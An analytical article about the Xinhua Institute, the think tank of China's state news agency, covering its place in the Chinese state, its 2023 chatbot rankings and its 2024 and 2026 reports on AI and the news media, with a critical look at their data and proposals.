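# The Xinhua Institute's reports on artificial intelligence and China's positions on AI governance

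## What is the Xinhua Institute, and who runs it?

The Xinhua Institute (新华社研究院) is the think tank of Xinhua News Agency, China's state news agency. Its staff write reports on Chinese politics and society, China's foreign relations and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The known AI reports are a 2023 test of Chinese language models and two reports on AI and the news media. The institute released the two media reports at the World Media Summit, an international meeting of news organisations, one in October 2024 and the other in November 2026.

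Over the same years, the Chinese government has issued its own proposals for governing AI across borders, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023. The institute's staff work for a state body, but the institute is not a ministry and its reports are not policy. Readers who use the reports as a guide to official thinking, or simply as research, need to know where that body sits in the Chinese state.

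### The agency above it

The Chinese Communist Party founded Xinhua News Agency in 1931 as the Red China News Agency. It is now formally a ministry-level institution under the State Council, China's cabinet, and shares the top rank among state media with the *People's Daily*, according to an older copy of the encyclopedia article *Xinhua News Agency*. Its president sits on the Party's Central Committee.

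Fu Hua, the current president of Xinhua News Agency and a former Party secretary of the newspaper *Beijing Daily*, took over in June 2022. That September, Fu declared that "Xinhua will never depart from the party line, not even for a minute", according to a newer copy of the article *Xinhua News Agency*. Fu still held the post in November 2026, when the agency quoted its president on the World Media Summit in 新华社's *世界媒体峰会为完善全球传播治理汇聚力量* (2026). The Chinese military's news site reprinted that article with the reporters' names as *共迎智能变革 共担媒体使命* (孙, 曹 and colleagues, 2026), which also quotes Lü Yansong (吕岩松) as the agency's editor-in-chief.

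Xinhua had 181 bureaus around the world by 2021. The United States does not treat it as an ordinary news organisation. The State Department designated it a foreign mission in 2020, and in May 2021 Xinhua registered in the US as a foreign agent, which the Justice Department had demanded of its American branch in 2018.

Media scholars have called the agency the "eyes and tongue" of the Party. It publishes news for the public in many languages (the tongue), and its journalists also write less visible reports for officials (the eyes). Agency staff, rather than the national mail, deliver some of this material, according to *Xinhua News*, another encyclopedia entry. The internal reports include *Internal Reference*, which is three to ten pages long. Zheng Tao, a former director, described Xinhua as a bridge that carries the people's demands to the Party and the Party's policies to the people.

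### What a Chinese state think tank does

Chinese policy treats think tanks as part of the state system, whereas many English-speaking readers would expect a private body that tries to influence the state from outside. The governing document is a set of opinions that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly, which DigiChina translates as *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (2015). The Chinese text, 中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅's *关于加强中国特色新型智库建设的意见*, describes think tanks as an important support for Party and government decisions and as part of the country's soft power. That soft-power role includes presenting a good image of socialist China and spreading Chinese culture and contemporary Chinese values abroad.

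So a state think tank addresses both the officials above it and an audience abroad. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, titled its study of think tanks under Xi Jinping *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, which reflects both roles.

Private advice to leaders is hard to observe, but scholars' profiles give some idea of how much it counts in their careers. One researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body with no tie to Xinhua, has a faculty page at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The page lists 11 books, more than 30 papers, over ten academy awards for submitting information to superiors, a first prize for a policy report, and a report on which central leaders wrote comments. In this system a leader's handwritten remark (批示) is a career achievement, much as a prominent publication would be elsewhere.

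How much of this work the Xinhua Institute does is not public, but it probably does some, since its parent already produces internal reports for officials. Outsiders can therefore read what the institute tells the world's media about AI, but not what it may tell officials.

The institute is also one of China's "national high-end think tanks" (国家高端智库), a designation the state began piloting in December 2015 with 25 institutions. Ten of those were comprehensive research bodies directly under the Party leadership, the State Council or the Central Military Commission. *A practical guide to China's 29 "national high-end think tanks"* (2021), published by the Chinese affairs newsletter Pekingnology, puts the total at 29 by January 2021. Lingua Sinica, a site about Chinese-language media, describes Xinhua's as the only one with a media focus in its undated profile *Xinhua News Agency National High-End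 Think Tank*.

### Two Chinese names for one publisher

Xinhua often uses the rank "national high-end think tank" as a name, which causes some confusion. In Chinese, the think tank appears sometimes as 新华社研究院 (the Xinhua Institute) and sometimes as 新华社国家高端智库 (Xinhua's national high-end think tank).

The 2026 AI report shows that both names refer to the same publisher. On the morning of 7 November 2026, Xinhua put the full text online as 新华社研究院's *“人工智能+媒体”全球发展年度蓝皮书（2026）* (2026), with the institute in the source line. That evening, in *《“人工智能+媒体”全球发展年度蓝皮书（2026）》智库报告发布*, the agency's reporters 李 and 吴 (2026) announced the same document as a publication of the national high-end think tank. Four days later, the agency's English service again credited it to the Xinhua Institute, in Xinhua's *AI reshaping global media landscape, bringing opportunities and challenges* (2026).

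The 2024 report followed the same pattern. The English announcement, which the South African outlet African Times republished as *Think Tank Report On News Media Responsibility, Mission In AI Era Released* (2024), named the Xinhua Institute as the publisher. In a single document two years later, 新华社研究院 attributed the 2024 report to the national high-end think tank but attributed a 2024 survey of the media industry to the institute.

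A July 2026 report on the American journalist Edgar Snow suggests how the names are used. The national high-end think tank issued the report, but 何 (2026), in *新华社国家高端智库发布《斯诺精神遗产的当代价值与世界意义》智库报告*, reported that a joint team from the Xinhua Institute and Peking University's journalism school wrote it. On this evidence, reports carry the longer name and the institute's staff do the research. The longer name may also cover other parts of the agency. The difference has no practical effect for the AI reports.

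In a photo caption, MERICS uses a third name for the agency's think tank, the English "New China Research". *Xinhua* means "new China", and the English name's initials match NCR, the abbreviation Lingua Sinica gives for the national high-end think tank.

### Leadership, departments and usual subjects

Liu Gang headed the institute in June 2023, according to a short notice, Belt and Road Studies Network's *Liu Gang, President of Xinhua Institute meets with Stephen Brawer* (2023). On 14 June, he met the chairman of a Swedish institute that studies the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad. Liu described the Xinhua Institute's recent research and invited the Swedish side to join studies of the initiative. They met alongside a human rights forum in Beijing. The State Council's information office, the foreign ministry and China's development aid agency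 hosted the forum, and Xinhua was one of its two organisers.

Public sources do not confirm whether Liu still runs the institute at the end of 2026, who any deputies are, or whether it has an academic committee, a panel of senior scholars that might be expected to vouch for its research standards. This public record is thin for an organisation that addresses reports to the world's media. The agency's president is the only person in the hierarchy above the AI reports whose position in 2026 is certain.

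According to Lingua Sinica, the institute has six centres, which cover national strategy, world affairs, economic research, communication strategy, public policy and public opinion. None specialises in technology, but the effect of AI on news and public opinion is a natural topic for at least two of them. This fits the institute's choice of topic in 2024 and 2026, when it wrote about AI and the media rather than, say, the safety testing of advanced models.

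The institute's founding date is doubtful. Lingua Sinica gives it as 01.02.2021, but says in the same profile that the institute set up an international committee of Belt and Road think tanks in 2019. Early 2021 may be when the institute was reorganised or formally registered, but that is a guess. The committee has more than 130 member think tanks, by its founder's count. It is probably the body known in English as the Belt and Road Studies Network, for which the institute serves as secretariat.

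Most of the institute's output is not about AI. In July 2023 it launched a report on the "Second Integration", Xi Jinping's term for joining Marxism with traditional Chinese culture. In February 2025 it took a report on exchange between civilisations to a China–Japan dialogue in Tokyo. In June 2026 it published "Chinese Youth: Strivers and Global Contributors in the New Era", which the Belt and Road Studies Network lists on its website.

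The Snow report is typical of the genre. Snow travelled to the Communist base area in north-west China in 1936 and wrote *Red Star Over China*, a sympathetic account that made the Party known abroad. The institute and its university partners released their study on the ninetieth anniversary of that journey, at a conference that Xinhua and Peking University held for about 160 guests. They argued, in 何's summary, that Snow had understood China because he looked at it from the standpoint of its people, and they called for "new Snows" to come and do the same. The study serves the soft-power task that the two general offices set in 2015. Readers can expect the institute's AI reports to be similarly timed to an anniversary or a summit, aimed at a foreign audience, and concluded with an appeal for cooperation.

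### Who writes the AI reports

The English announcements of both media reports and the Chinese announcements of the 2026 report credit the institution and name no individual author. The 2026 report ends with a "compilation note and acknowledgements" (编写说明与致谢), which is the most likely place to find its compilers' names. A joint team produced the Snow report, so the AI reports were probably written by groups too.

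The people named in the coverage are reporters. 李 and 吴 wrote the news item on the 2026 release, and neither is said to have worked on the report. The same is true of 陈, 吴 and 宋 (2026), who wrote the agency's longer feature a day later, *新华社蓝皮书详解智能传播生态下媒体共治之策*. These reporters work for the newsroom, which covers the institute's reports as news.

Xinhua covers the institute's reports favourably. 陈 and colleagues quote Nick Brauns, editor-in-chief of the German newspaper *junge Welt*, who found the report very valuable and thought it could help developing countries catch up in AI. They quote no critics. These Xinhua reporters gathered praise for a report by Xinhua's own think tank, at a summit that Xinhua was hosting with the Beijing city government. Organisations commonly publicise their own work, but neither this coverage nor reprints abroad count as outside review. *African Times* ran its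 article on the 2024 report in partnership with Xinhua.

When the Xinhua Institute gives examples of AI in journalism, its researchers are sometimes writing about their own employer. The examples include the Xinhua newsroom's tools, such as a press conference assistant that is claimed to speed up the average story by about 40 minutes.

Xinhuanet (新华网) is another separate organisation, and the easiest of the three to mistake for the institute because the institute's reports appear on its website. It began as the agency's website and is now a publicly traded, state-owned company that the agency controls. It develops products with commercial partners. In December 2025, for instance, it launched an AI agent for checking rumours about food and health with the University of Science and Technology of China and the payment company Alipay.

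Xinhuanet also has a research arm, the Xinhuanet Cultural Industry Research Institute (新华网文化产业研究院), whose Chinese name differs from the Xinhua Institute's by only a few characters. *《中国传媒经济发展报告（2026）》发布* (张, 2026), a news item on a yearly study of China's media economy, lists it as a partner in collecting case studies of how media organisations build text collections and trade datasets. A team at the Communication University of China wrote the study, which also discusses AI in the media and came out within weeks of the Xinhua Institute's 2026 report. On Xinhua's website, the source line above a text helps show where it came from. The line reads 新华社研究院 for the Xinhua Institute's 2026 report and 新华网 for the news items about that report.

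## Which AI reports has the institute published, and what evidence do they use?

The Xinhua Institute has published at least four AI reports, counting both editions of its 2023 test of language models.

| Date | English title | Chinese title | Place and occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI Large Model Experience Report (translated) | 人工智能大模型体验报告 | No launch event known |
| August 2023 | AI Large Model Experience Report 2.0 (translated) | 人工智能大模型体验报告2.0 | No launch event known |
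| 14 October 2024 | Responsibility and Mission of News Media in AI Era | 人工智能时代新闻媒体的责任与使命 | Urumqi, sixth World Media Summit |
| 7 November 2026 | AI Plus Media: Global Development Report 2026 | “人工智能+媒体”全球发展年度蓝皮书（2026） | Beijing, seventh World Media Summit |

The institute collected its own evidence for the first three reports by grading chatbots and questioning news organisations. For the 2026 report, it relied mostly on figures from other sources.

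### The 2023 tests of language models

The institute's China Enterprise Development Research Centre (中国企业发展研究中心) ran both tests. The covers describe it as a branch of Xinhua's national high-end think tank, and it is not among the six centres that Lingua Sinica lists. The August edition names its team, unlike the announcements of the later media reports. Its advisers were two senior editors from Xinhua's *Economic Information Daily* (经济参考报) and two members of Peking University's institute of culture and communication.

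For the first edition, Xinhua News Agency's research centre put 300 questions to eight chatbots between 22 and 26 May 2023. They were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the open model Vicuna-13B and five Chinese products. Each answer earned up to five points, so the maximum score was 1,500. GPT-4 came first with 1,246 points, GPT-3.5 second with 1,148 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot third with 1,112. The part scores for the two OpenAI models add up to 1,256 and 1,163 instead, but this doesn't change the ranking.

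The sample answers show how limited these products were. When the testers asked for an essay about alcohol in under 100 characters that avoided the character 酒 (alcohol), all five Chinese chatbots and GPT-3.5 used it. The testers also asked how long a book is if a reader has finished two-thirds of it and has read 90 pages more than remain. Zhipu AI's ChatGLM answered 3,900 pages instead of the correct 270.

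The second edition, 新华社研究院中国企业发展研究中心's *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023), covered eight Chinese chatbots and no foreign ones. As a yardstick, the centre had university-educated people answer the questions as an open-book exam. Testing ran from 31 July to 4 August, with 500 questions in four parts:

- **Basic ability (150 questions):** language, longer conversations, work across text and images, and "AI for good" (AI向善), the steering of AI towards human benefit.
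- **"IQ" (125 questions):** common knowledge, specialist knowledge and logic.
- **"EQ" (75 questions):** awkward situations, double meanings and personal relationships.
- **Usefulness at work (150 questions):** practical jobs such as summarising or writing code, and new ideas.

Professors, industry specialists, company chief executives and founders of online media accounts graded the answers independently. They gave open-ended answers up to five points, depending on how much editing the answers would need before use. On questions with one right answer, a correct reply earned four points, or five with an explanation, and a wrong reply that included some reasoning earned three. A chatbot could therefore get all of those questions wrong and still collect 60% of the points for them, which probably helps explain why the totals are so close.

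| | Total | Basic ability | "IQ" | "EQ" | Usefulness at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,014 | 193 | 153 | 371 | 297 |
| iFlytek SparkDesk | 1,013 | 180 | 147 | 337 | 350 |
| Baidu ERNIE Bot | 1,010 | 189 | 145 | 342 | 335 |
| SenseTime SenseChat | 983 | 182 | 126 | 346 | 329 |
| Zhipu AI ChatGLM | 983 | 182 | 147 | 338 | 316 |
| 360 Zhinao | 951 | 181 | 125 | 338 | 308 |
| Kunlun Tiangong | 943 | 166 | 133 | 335 | 309 |
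| Alibaba Tongyi Qianwen | 935 | 170 | 120 | 337 | 309 |
| Langboat Mchat | 932 | 167 | 117 | 340 | 309 |

iFlytek finished one point behind people. It trailed them by 53 points on the first three parts and made up the same number on usefulness at work, where all eight chatbots beat the human answers.

The near tie depends on how the centre combined the parts. It published the weights within each part but not the weights between them. It said it wanted to emphasise basic ability and IQ, yet those two parts have 55% of the questions and only about a third of the points. EQ has 15% of the questions and another third of the points. Small changes to the weights would have altered the result. For example, doubling the weight of basic ability puts Baidu ahead of iFlytek.

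The centre warned that its results were unavoidably somewhat subjective, and its praise for some flawed answers supports this. It presented SenseTime's reply to a statistics question as the only correct and fully explained one, but the reply wrongly claims that ordinary linear regression can handle only one input variable. The centre also praised iFlytek's explanation of the English idiom "have one foot in the grave". The idiom means being close to death, but iFlytek's answer treats it mainly as a phrase for serious difficulty or failure.

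Press coverage was even less precise. *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models* (Ma, 2023) named Alibaba among the companies that followed iFlytek, although Alibaba came seventh of eight. 环球网's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布* promoted 360's product as "first tier" in China. The product came fifth, though it was one point behind the joint runners-up on basic ability. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, credited Baidu with the most impressive language ability, but Baidu led in basic ability, of which language is one component.

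A test like this can show roughly which chatbots a panel of Chinese judges found useful in one week of 2023, but not which of two products a few points apart is better. The August edition also could not compare the chatbots with the leading American models, which the centre had dropped. The test provides little evidence about safety, since "AI for good" made up only a tenth of the basic ability score.

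No third edition of the rankings is known. The centre announced two further studies, on innovation in China's AI industry and in its self-driving market, but it is unclear whether either appeared. The list at the top of this section may therefore be incomplete.

### The 2024 survey of news organisations

In October 2024 the institute released "Responsibility and Mission of News Media in AI Era" at the opening of the World Media Summit in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. Its four parts cover the opportunities and challenges that AI creates for news media, the media's mission, and how far newsrooms understand and use the technology. According to African Times, the researchers interviewed media organisations, technology companies and research institutes, and sent questionnaires in several languages to news outlets.

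The main figures come from the questionnaire, which the institute ran in 2024. Xinhua's *Think tank report explores opportunities, challenges for news media in AI era* (2024) reported more than 1,000 respondents from 53 countries and regions. They worked in newspapers, magazines, broadcasting, news agencies, websites and mobile apps.

- 66% viewed the effect of generative AI on the industry positively.
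- 51.2% had started to use AI technologies.
- 76.4% worried about distorted or inaccurate news leads and materials.
- 85.6% thought that the use of generative AI needed better regulation.

These answers are consistent, because an editor can expect AI to speed up production and still worry about its effect on accuracy. It is unclear which tools the second figure covers. Xinhua wrote of "AI technologies", which could include transcription software that newsrooms had used for years, whereas AAP's *Global media leaders gather in Xinjiang to navigate AI's transformative impact* says that over half of the organisations were already using generative AI.

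It is also unclear whether the 1,000 respondents are organisations or individuals, because Xinhua called them "respondents" in one sentence and "news media" in another. If several people at one outlet answered, the 51.2% is not a share of outlets. Xinhua's summary does not give the response rate, a breakdown by country or how the institute chose whom to ask. A random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but nothing suggests that this one was random. Outlets with an interest in AI or ties to Xinhua may well have been more likely to reply. The survey is a useful record of what a large and varied group of news people told a Chinese state think tank in 2024, but it is weak evidence about newsrooms worldwide.

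The announcements describe how newsrooms use AI in general terms, while the 2026 report is much more specific. For example, African Times' *AI Technology Empowers Media Development* lists background research, suggestions of sources and contacts, writing bots, audience profiles and chat-style news services, but names no newsroom that uses them.

### The 2026 report's borrowed data

"AI Plus Media: Global Development Report 2026" is about 15,000 Chinese characters long, according to a count by 李 and 吴. Its four parts are titled "new leap", "new change", "new challenges" and "new vision". The first part describes progress in AI and the second describes its use in newsrooms, so most of the statistics and cases discussed here come from those two.

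The Xinhua Institute used figures from at least ten outside bodies in the opening chapter. It cited Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, for the rise in AI agents' success rate on simulated computer tasks from about 12% to 66.3%. It also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, and that developers will use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Other figures came from the International Telecommunication Union, Microsoft and Chinese industry bodies.

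These are reasonable sources, and a think tank without its own technical laboratory has to use other organisations' data. But several of the numbers were old by November 2026. Stanford's Index came out on 13 April 2026 and covered developments in 2025, according to CGAIG's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary by a research centre at Fudan University. Another estimate, that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 had fallen to about 1/280 of what it had been, only runs to October 2024, two years before the institute published it.

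The institute also cited outside surveys to argue that, since 2024, newsrooms had shifted from asking whether to use AI to asking how to use it well. In a survey about AI by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 97% of 280 media leaders in 51 countries and regions considered back-office automation important. In another survey, mostly of American journalists, 82% used at least one AI tool, a figure that matches Muck Rack's *2026年全球新闻业现状报告* (2026). The share was also above 80% in a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of journalists in developing and emerging economies.

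The conclusion is plausible, but comparing the two figures cannot establish it. The 2024 figure of 51.2% measured AI adoption by news media, while the 82% is for individual journalists, who may use a chatbot even if their employer has not adopted AI. Repeating the 2024 questionnaire would have measured the change better.

### Two figures traced to their sources

The institute wrote that the length of task AI can complete on its own doubles about every seven months. This estimate, which covers the period since 2019, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then worked out how long a task, measured in human working time, each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate.

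The institute quoted the number correctly but left out the 50% threshold and didn't explain that the hours measure human working time. Readers could easily conclude that AI works alone and reliably for longer and longer periods. Chen and colleagues repeated the figure in Xinhua's feature a day later, also without a date.

By November 2026, the estimate of a seven-month doubling time was 20 months old, and METR had already noted in the original paper that progress might have sped up in 2024. Over 20 months, task length grows about sevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and 32-fold if it doubles every four. The seven-month estimate fairly summarized the trend from 2019 to early 2025 but probably understated the pace in November 2026.

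A chart in the same chapter shows that the share of web articles written mainly by AI rose from about 1% in early 2020 to 50.9% at the end of 2025, and then stayed at around half. The data come from Graphite, a search-marketing firm that first published its analysis in October 2025 as *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. Graphite samples articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and classifies them with AI-detection software.

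Detection software makes mistakes, but it rarely mistook human writing from early 2020 for AI writing. Hardly anyone was publishing AI-written articles then, so most of the 1% it flagged must be false alarms. The chart cannot show how often the software misses AI writing, or how it should treat an article that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

According to the institute, the share was still about half in 2026, so this figure was less out of date than METR's. The timing needs correcting, though, because Graphite's original analysis showed the share levelling off in 2024, well before the end of 2025.

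The institute's conclusion that the public information space was shifting from being led by people to being built jointly by people and machines is the weaker part. Graphite counted how many articles were published rather than how often they were read, and many web articles have almost no readers. The institute's own chapter illustrates the gap between supply and attention. In the first quarter of 2026, AI-generated works made up more than 95% of the "micro-dramas" (very short online serials) released in China but only 4% of core viewing.

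### Newsroom cases

The second chapter is more original, because it collects examples that few readers will have seen together. Some concern investigations that journalists could hardly have done by hand. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists worked with Norwegian researchers on a tool that found about 500 separate passports in more than 110,000 files. *The New York Times* has used a toolkit called Cheatsheet in dozens of investigations to extract quotations and to translate and sort documents.

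The examples also include smaller newsrooms. The Norwegian local paper *iTromsø* built a system, Djinn, that downloads municipal documents every day and picks out possible stories. It cut the time needed to review the relevant files from about two hours to 15 minutes, and 36 local newsrooms now use it. After floods in 2024, the Nigerian outlet *The Colonist Report* used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to analyse more than 3,000 pages of government documents about flood risk and aid projects.

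The Chinese cases are more about speed and volume. Besides the press conference assistant, Xinhua's tools include 36 digital news presenters, a voice-cloning platform for 23 languages and software said to cut the production time of short videos by over 80%. At the World AI Conference in 2026, reporters from the state broadcaster China Media Group used a Tencent agent that produced an interview outline in 30 seconds.

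Most of these results seem to come from the organisations that built or bought the tools, and some are harder for an outsider to check than others. A count of passports or participating newsrooms is fairly concrete, but an 80% saving means little without the original production time and the quality of the finished video. All the cases above are successes, so they show what AI can do in a newsroom but not how often such projects fail.

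The institute gave no results for one of its examples, an AI innovation base in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area. It praised the base for opening up new ideas for news production and predicted that the area's industrial system would lay a solid foundation for the media. The Beijing city government co-hosted the summit, which may explain why the institute included the example.

### Reports at the World AI Conference

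The Xinhua Institute is not known to have released an AI report at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the large annual meeting in Shanghai, in 2024, 2025 or 2026. It may have released one unnoticed at one of the conference's many side events, where organisations also release reports.

Several reports from WAIC 2026 could pass for the institute's work, partly because Xinhua or its website covered them:

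- **The 2026 global AI innovation index report.** The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University compiled this comparison of 46 countries, as Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) stated.
- **A report on discussion of China's "intelligent economy".** Xinhuanet, the agency's web company, hosted the launch on 19 July. Its Shanghai branch produced the report with Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and a media research institute, according to 曹 (2026), in *《2026中国智能经济议题涌现报告》在2026世界人工智能大会上发布*. The team analysed 831 texts by 541 professionals.
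- **A report on trends in global AI governance.** 姚 and colleagues (2026), in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, wrote it at Fudan University for a conference forum.

*实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (曹, 凌 and colleagues, 2025), which has no connection with WAIC, could also be confused with the institute's reports. Xinhuanet and the China Software Testing Centre collected its examples of AI in industry, and its subtitle uses the slogan "AI Plus" (人工智能+), which also appears in the title of the Xinhua Institute's 2026 report.

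## What do the reports say about AI's risks and how to govern them?

In both of its media reports, the Xinhua Institute treated AI mainly as a threat to reliable information and to the organisations that supply it. In 2024 it put most of the blame on people who misuse the technology. Two years later it also worried about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Agents can come between a news outlet and its readers even if nobody misuses them.

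### The Collingridge dilemma in the 2024 report

The institute argued in 2024 that AI, like earlier revolutions in communication technology, cannot escape the "Collingridge dilemma", which the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it fairly cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people foresaw how social media feeds would affect news while the companies were small, and by the time the effect was clear, a large advertising industry relied on the feeds.

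Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, since early judgements about a technology will often be wrong. The institute seems to have used the idea more loosely. Xinhua's summary describes the dilemma as a conflict between the need to develop AI and the need to govern it. Such a conflict calls for a compromise, whereas Collingridge was concerned with how to act before the evidence is in and still be able to change course later. None of the remedies Xinhua listed deals with this problem of timing.

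### From misuse to lost trust

In its 2024 report, the institute mainly argued that misuse of AI spreads misinformation widely, which makes the public lose the trust that news organisations depend on. It thought this had already set off a global credibility crisis, according to Xinhua (2024).

It also described a "collusion" effect between the technology's limitations and its users' private interests. Xinhua's summary gives no example, but one might be a chatbot inventing a shocking event and someone who earns money from clicks posting the story without checking it. Together, the software's error and the person's greed do more damage than either would alone.

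Some of the harms the institute listed can occur without deliberate deception. Biased data and algorithms, along with "filter bubbles" (feeds that mostly show people what they already agree with), make it harder for people to think independently and form sound values. The institute also warned that AI keeps improving the tools of opinion manipulation and information warfare. It expected the AI divide (智能鸿沟) to widen gaps between individuals, between city and countryside, and between the global North and South. It linked this divide to "technological hegemony", a common Chinese term for a few countries' dominance over key technologies.

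The first step in the chain is the easiest to believe, because generative AI plainly makes false material cheaper to produce. The institute's survey is not enough evidence that misinformation then leads to lost trust, because the respondents who worried about inaccurate material were news people describing a risk to their own work, not readers who had stopped believing the news. Readers may also distrust an outlet for reasons unrelated to AI, such as who owns it, which is an awkward subject for a state news agency. Xinhua's summaries do not identify who is behind the manipulation and information warfare, although governments can manipulate opinion through media they control.

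Under the slogans "people first" and "AI for good" (智能向善), the institute asked news organisations to do four things:

- adopt AI faster, to make their work more valuable;
- use it ethically and set firm standards;
- take social responsibility and "optimize the cognitive environment";
- promote dialogue and cooperation on global governance.

Faster adoption makes little sense as a remedy for harm that AI causes unless newsrooms can use AI to check claims about as quickly as others can fake them. "Optimizing the cognitive environment" is vague enough to cover both correcting falsehoods and steering public opinion. All four tasks are for the media to carry out. Although most respondents wanted better regulation, Xinhua's summaries include no proposal for a particular law, regulator or technical standard.

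### The four risks in the 2026 report

In 2026 the institute linked each risk of AI to a benefit. It said AI produces more content but makes forgery easy, and opens new channels to audiences but weakens the media's direct link with them. It also said AI makes newsrooms more efficient while placing greater demands on their organisation and professional standards, and reaches more people while widening the divide between regions.

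**Fabricated content.** In their feature for Xinhua, 陈 and colleagues summarised this risk as deepfakes that blur true and false, facts invented by chatbots, and distrust that spreads through society. Fraud is probably the best-documented harm from deepfakes, while loss of trust in the news is much harder to measure. 杨 (2026), in *有图有真相？AI时代，眼见未必为实*, a commentary for *China Youth Daily*, described a gang that used face-swapping and voice synthesis to invent a military officer. The gang had 13 victims and moved more than 13 million yuan.

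The institute concluded that forgery makes journalists more valuable, because society needs "gatekeepers" who verify information. That is plausible, but verification only helps if readers can tell which outlets do it and still use them.

News organisations used to control both the production of news and the main ways to reach it. The institute argued that AI agents now search for information, select it, combine it and retell it. A reader may get the substance of an article without visiting the outlet that paid for the reporting.

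In its 2026 report, the institute cited research by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research which found that people wanted information or advice for a decision in nearly half of their requests to ChatGPT. It also noted that automated programs produced more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. The ChatGPT figure is more relevant, because automated traffic also includes search engines' crawlers and malicious bots and so does not measure how much news people get through AI.

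The institute also saw an opportunity for media to supply content "to agents" as well as to businesses and consumers. Part of an article's value would then come from how often AI systems use or cite it. Developers are running short of good human writing, so verified reporting should become scarce and sought after. 杨's account of AI training supports this. False or low-quality AI content can end up in the data for later models, and some people plant errors there on purpose, which is called data poisoning. But developers may not pay for verified reporting if they can copy it for free.

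**Weak skills and standards in newsrooms.** The institute was worried that news organisations are changing faster than their skills allow. In a China Daily article (2024), its head, Liu Gang, had named internal resistance to AI-generated content, outdated workflows and the need to develop staff as problems, and thought the industry barely ready for the speed of change. Liu said only 10.2% of the 1,094 media organisations in the institute's survey were actively embracing generative AI, while another 41% were exploring it. Xinhua combined the two groups when it described 51.2% as having started to use AI, so most of that 51.2% were still experimenting.

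Weak standards matter more as AI use grows. According to the institute, a Reuters tool has written summaries for 94% of the agency's major stories. At that scale, an editor who stops checking closely could let the same kind of mistake into many articles.

**A widening AI divide.** The institute cited Microsoft's estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025. The share was above 30% in 26 economies. These figures show a large gap between countries but not whether it is growing. The institute also pointed to fast growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because models had become better at handling Asian languages. South Korea and Japan are rich, so this is weak evidence that poorer countries are catching up.

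The institute praised open models, which anyone can download and adapt, for widening access to AI. It noted that Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. This argument also promotes Chinese technology, but open models do help users with little money. Using free models still requires computers, trained staff and data in local languages. A Lao representative at a Chinese internet conference in November 2026 listed shortages of all three. Media leaders from developing countries and small island states also considered the AI divide urgent, according to Beijing Review's *How the world's press confronts AI* (2026).

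### Five roles for the media

The institute proposed five roles for news organisations in response to these risks. The headings of its last chapter link each role to an aim that the world's media should agree on. The announcements contain few practical measures, and most of the concrete ideas in 陈 and colleagues' feature came from guests at the summit.

| Role | Aim in the chapter heading | Nearest proposal from a summit guest |
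|---|---|---|
| "Enablers" of technological inclusiveness | Innovation and development | Countries with more advanced AI share knowledge, tools and experience |
| "Pioneers" in digital ethics | Using AI for good | Newsrooms protect editorial judgement, cultural understanding and professional conduct |
| "Co-builders" of rules for using AI | Joint governance | Media worldwide agree on rules of use, borrowing from UN-style cooperation |
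| "Guardians" of digital rights and interests | Copyright protection | Media refuse to be mere suppliers of text for AI |
| "Bridge-builders" for exchange and mutual learning | Development of civilisations | None reported |

The practical task for enablers is to pass on tools that work, as happened with *iTromsø*'s document system in Norway. The head of Ecuador's public media company asked for countries to share tools in the same way.

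Iqbal Survé, chairman of the South African group Independent Media, proposed the common rules and wanted newsrooms to apply them in their daily work. A shared code could, for example, require outlets to label AI-generated pictures. But it would be hard to enforce, and the feature does not explain who would check that outlets followed the code or what would happen to those that ignored it.

In the institute's heading for the "guardian" role, "digital rights" means copyright, though English readers could easily misunderstand it because the phrase often refers to privacy and free expression online. In practice, guardians would probably seek credit and payment when AI companies use their articles. Of the roles, this one most directly serves the media's finances, and it addresses the threat from AI intermediaries better than a general appeal to ethics does.

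Bridge-building is the least specific role. It resembles the soft-power task that Chinese policy sets for think tanks. It has little to do with AI, except that automatic translation makes exchange between cultures cheaper.

### What changed once agents arrived

The institute's view of how AI affects the media's ties with its audience changed most. In 2024 it expected audience profiles to strengthen those ties and chat to turn one-way news into a conversation, as African Times reported. In 2026 it warned that AI was weakening them. The two views are compatible because a newspaper's own chatbot can bring readers closer, while another company's agent can answer their questions so well that they no longer need the newspaper.

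The 2026 report also traces the use of AI in newsrooms, using an index of more than 3,800 public cases. Before 2019, media mostly used AI for narrow jobs such as recommending stories or recognising speech. Generative tools spread through editing and search from 2023, and from 2025 agents began to organise tasks and coordinate parts of the work. This helps explain why the institute's concerns extended beyond bad actors, since a publisher can lose its audience even when people use agents in ordinary, honest ways.

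Copyright has its own heading in 2026 but does not appear in Xinhua's summaries of the 2024 report. The 2026 headings and announcements do not mention filter bubbles, information warfare or technological hegemony, which were subjects of the 2024 report. The institute may have dropped these subjects or simply given them less space. It also left out the Collingridge dilemma when it recalled the 2024 report in its new introduction.

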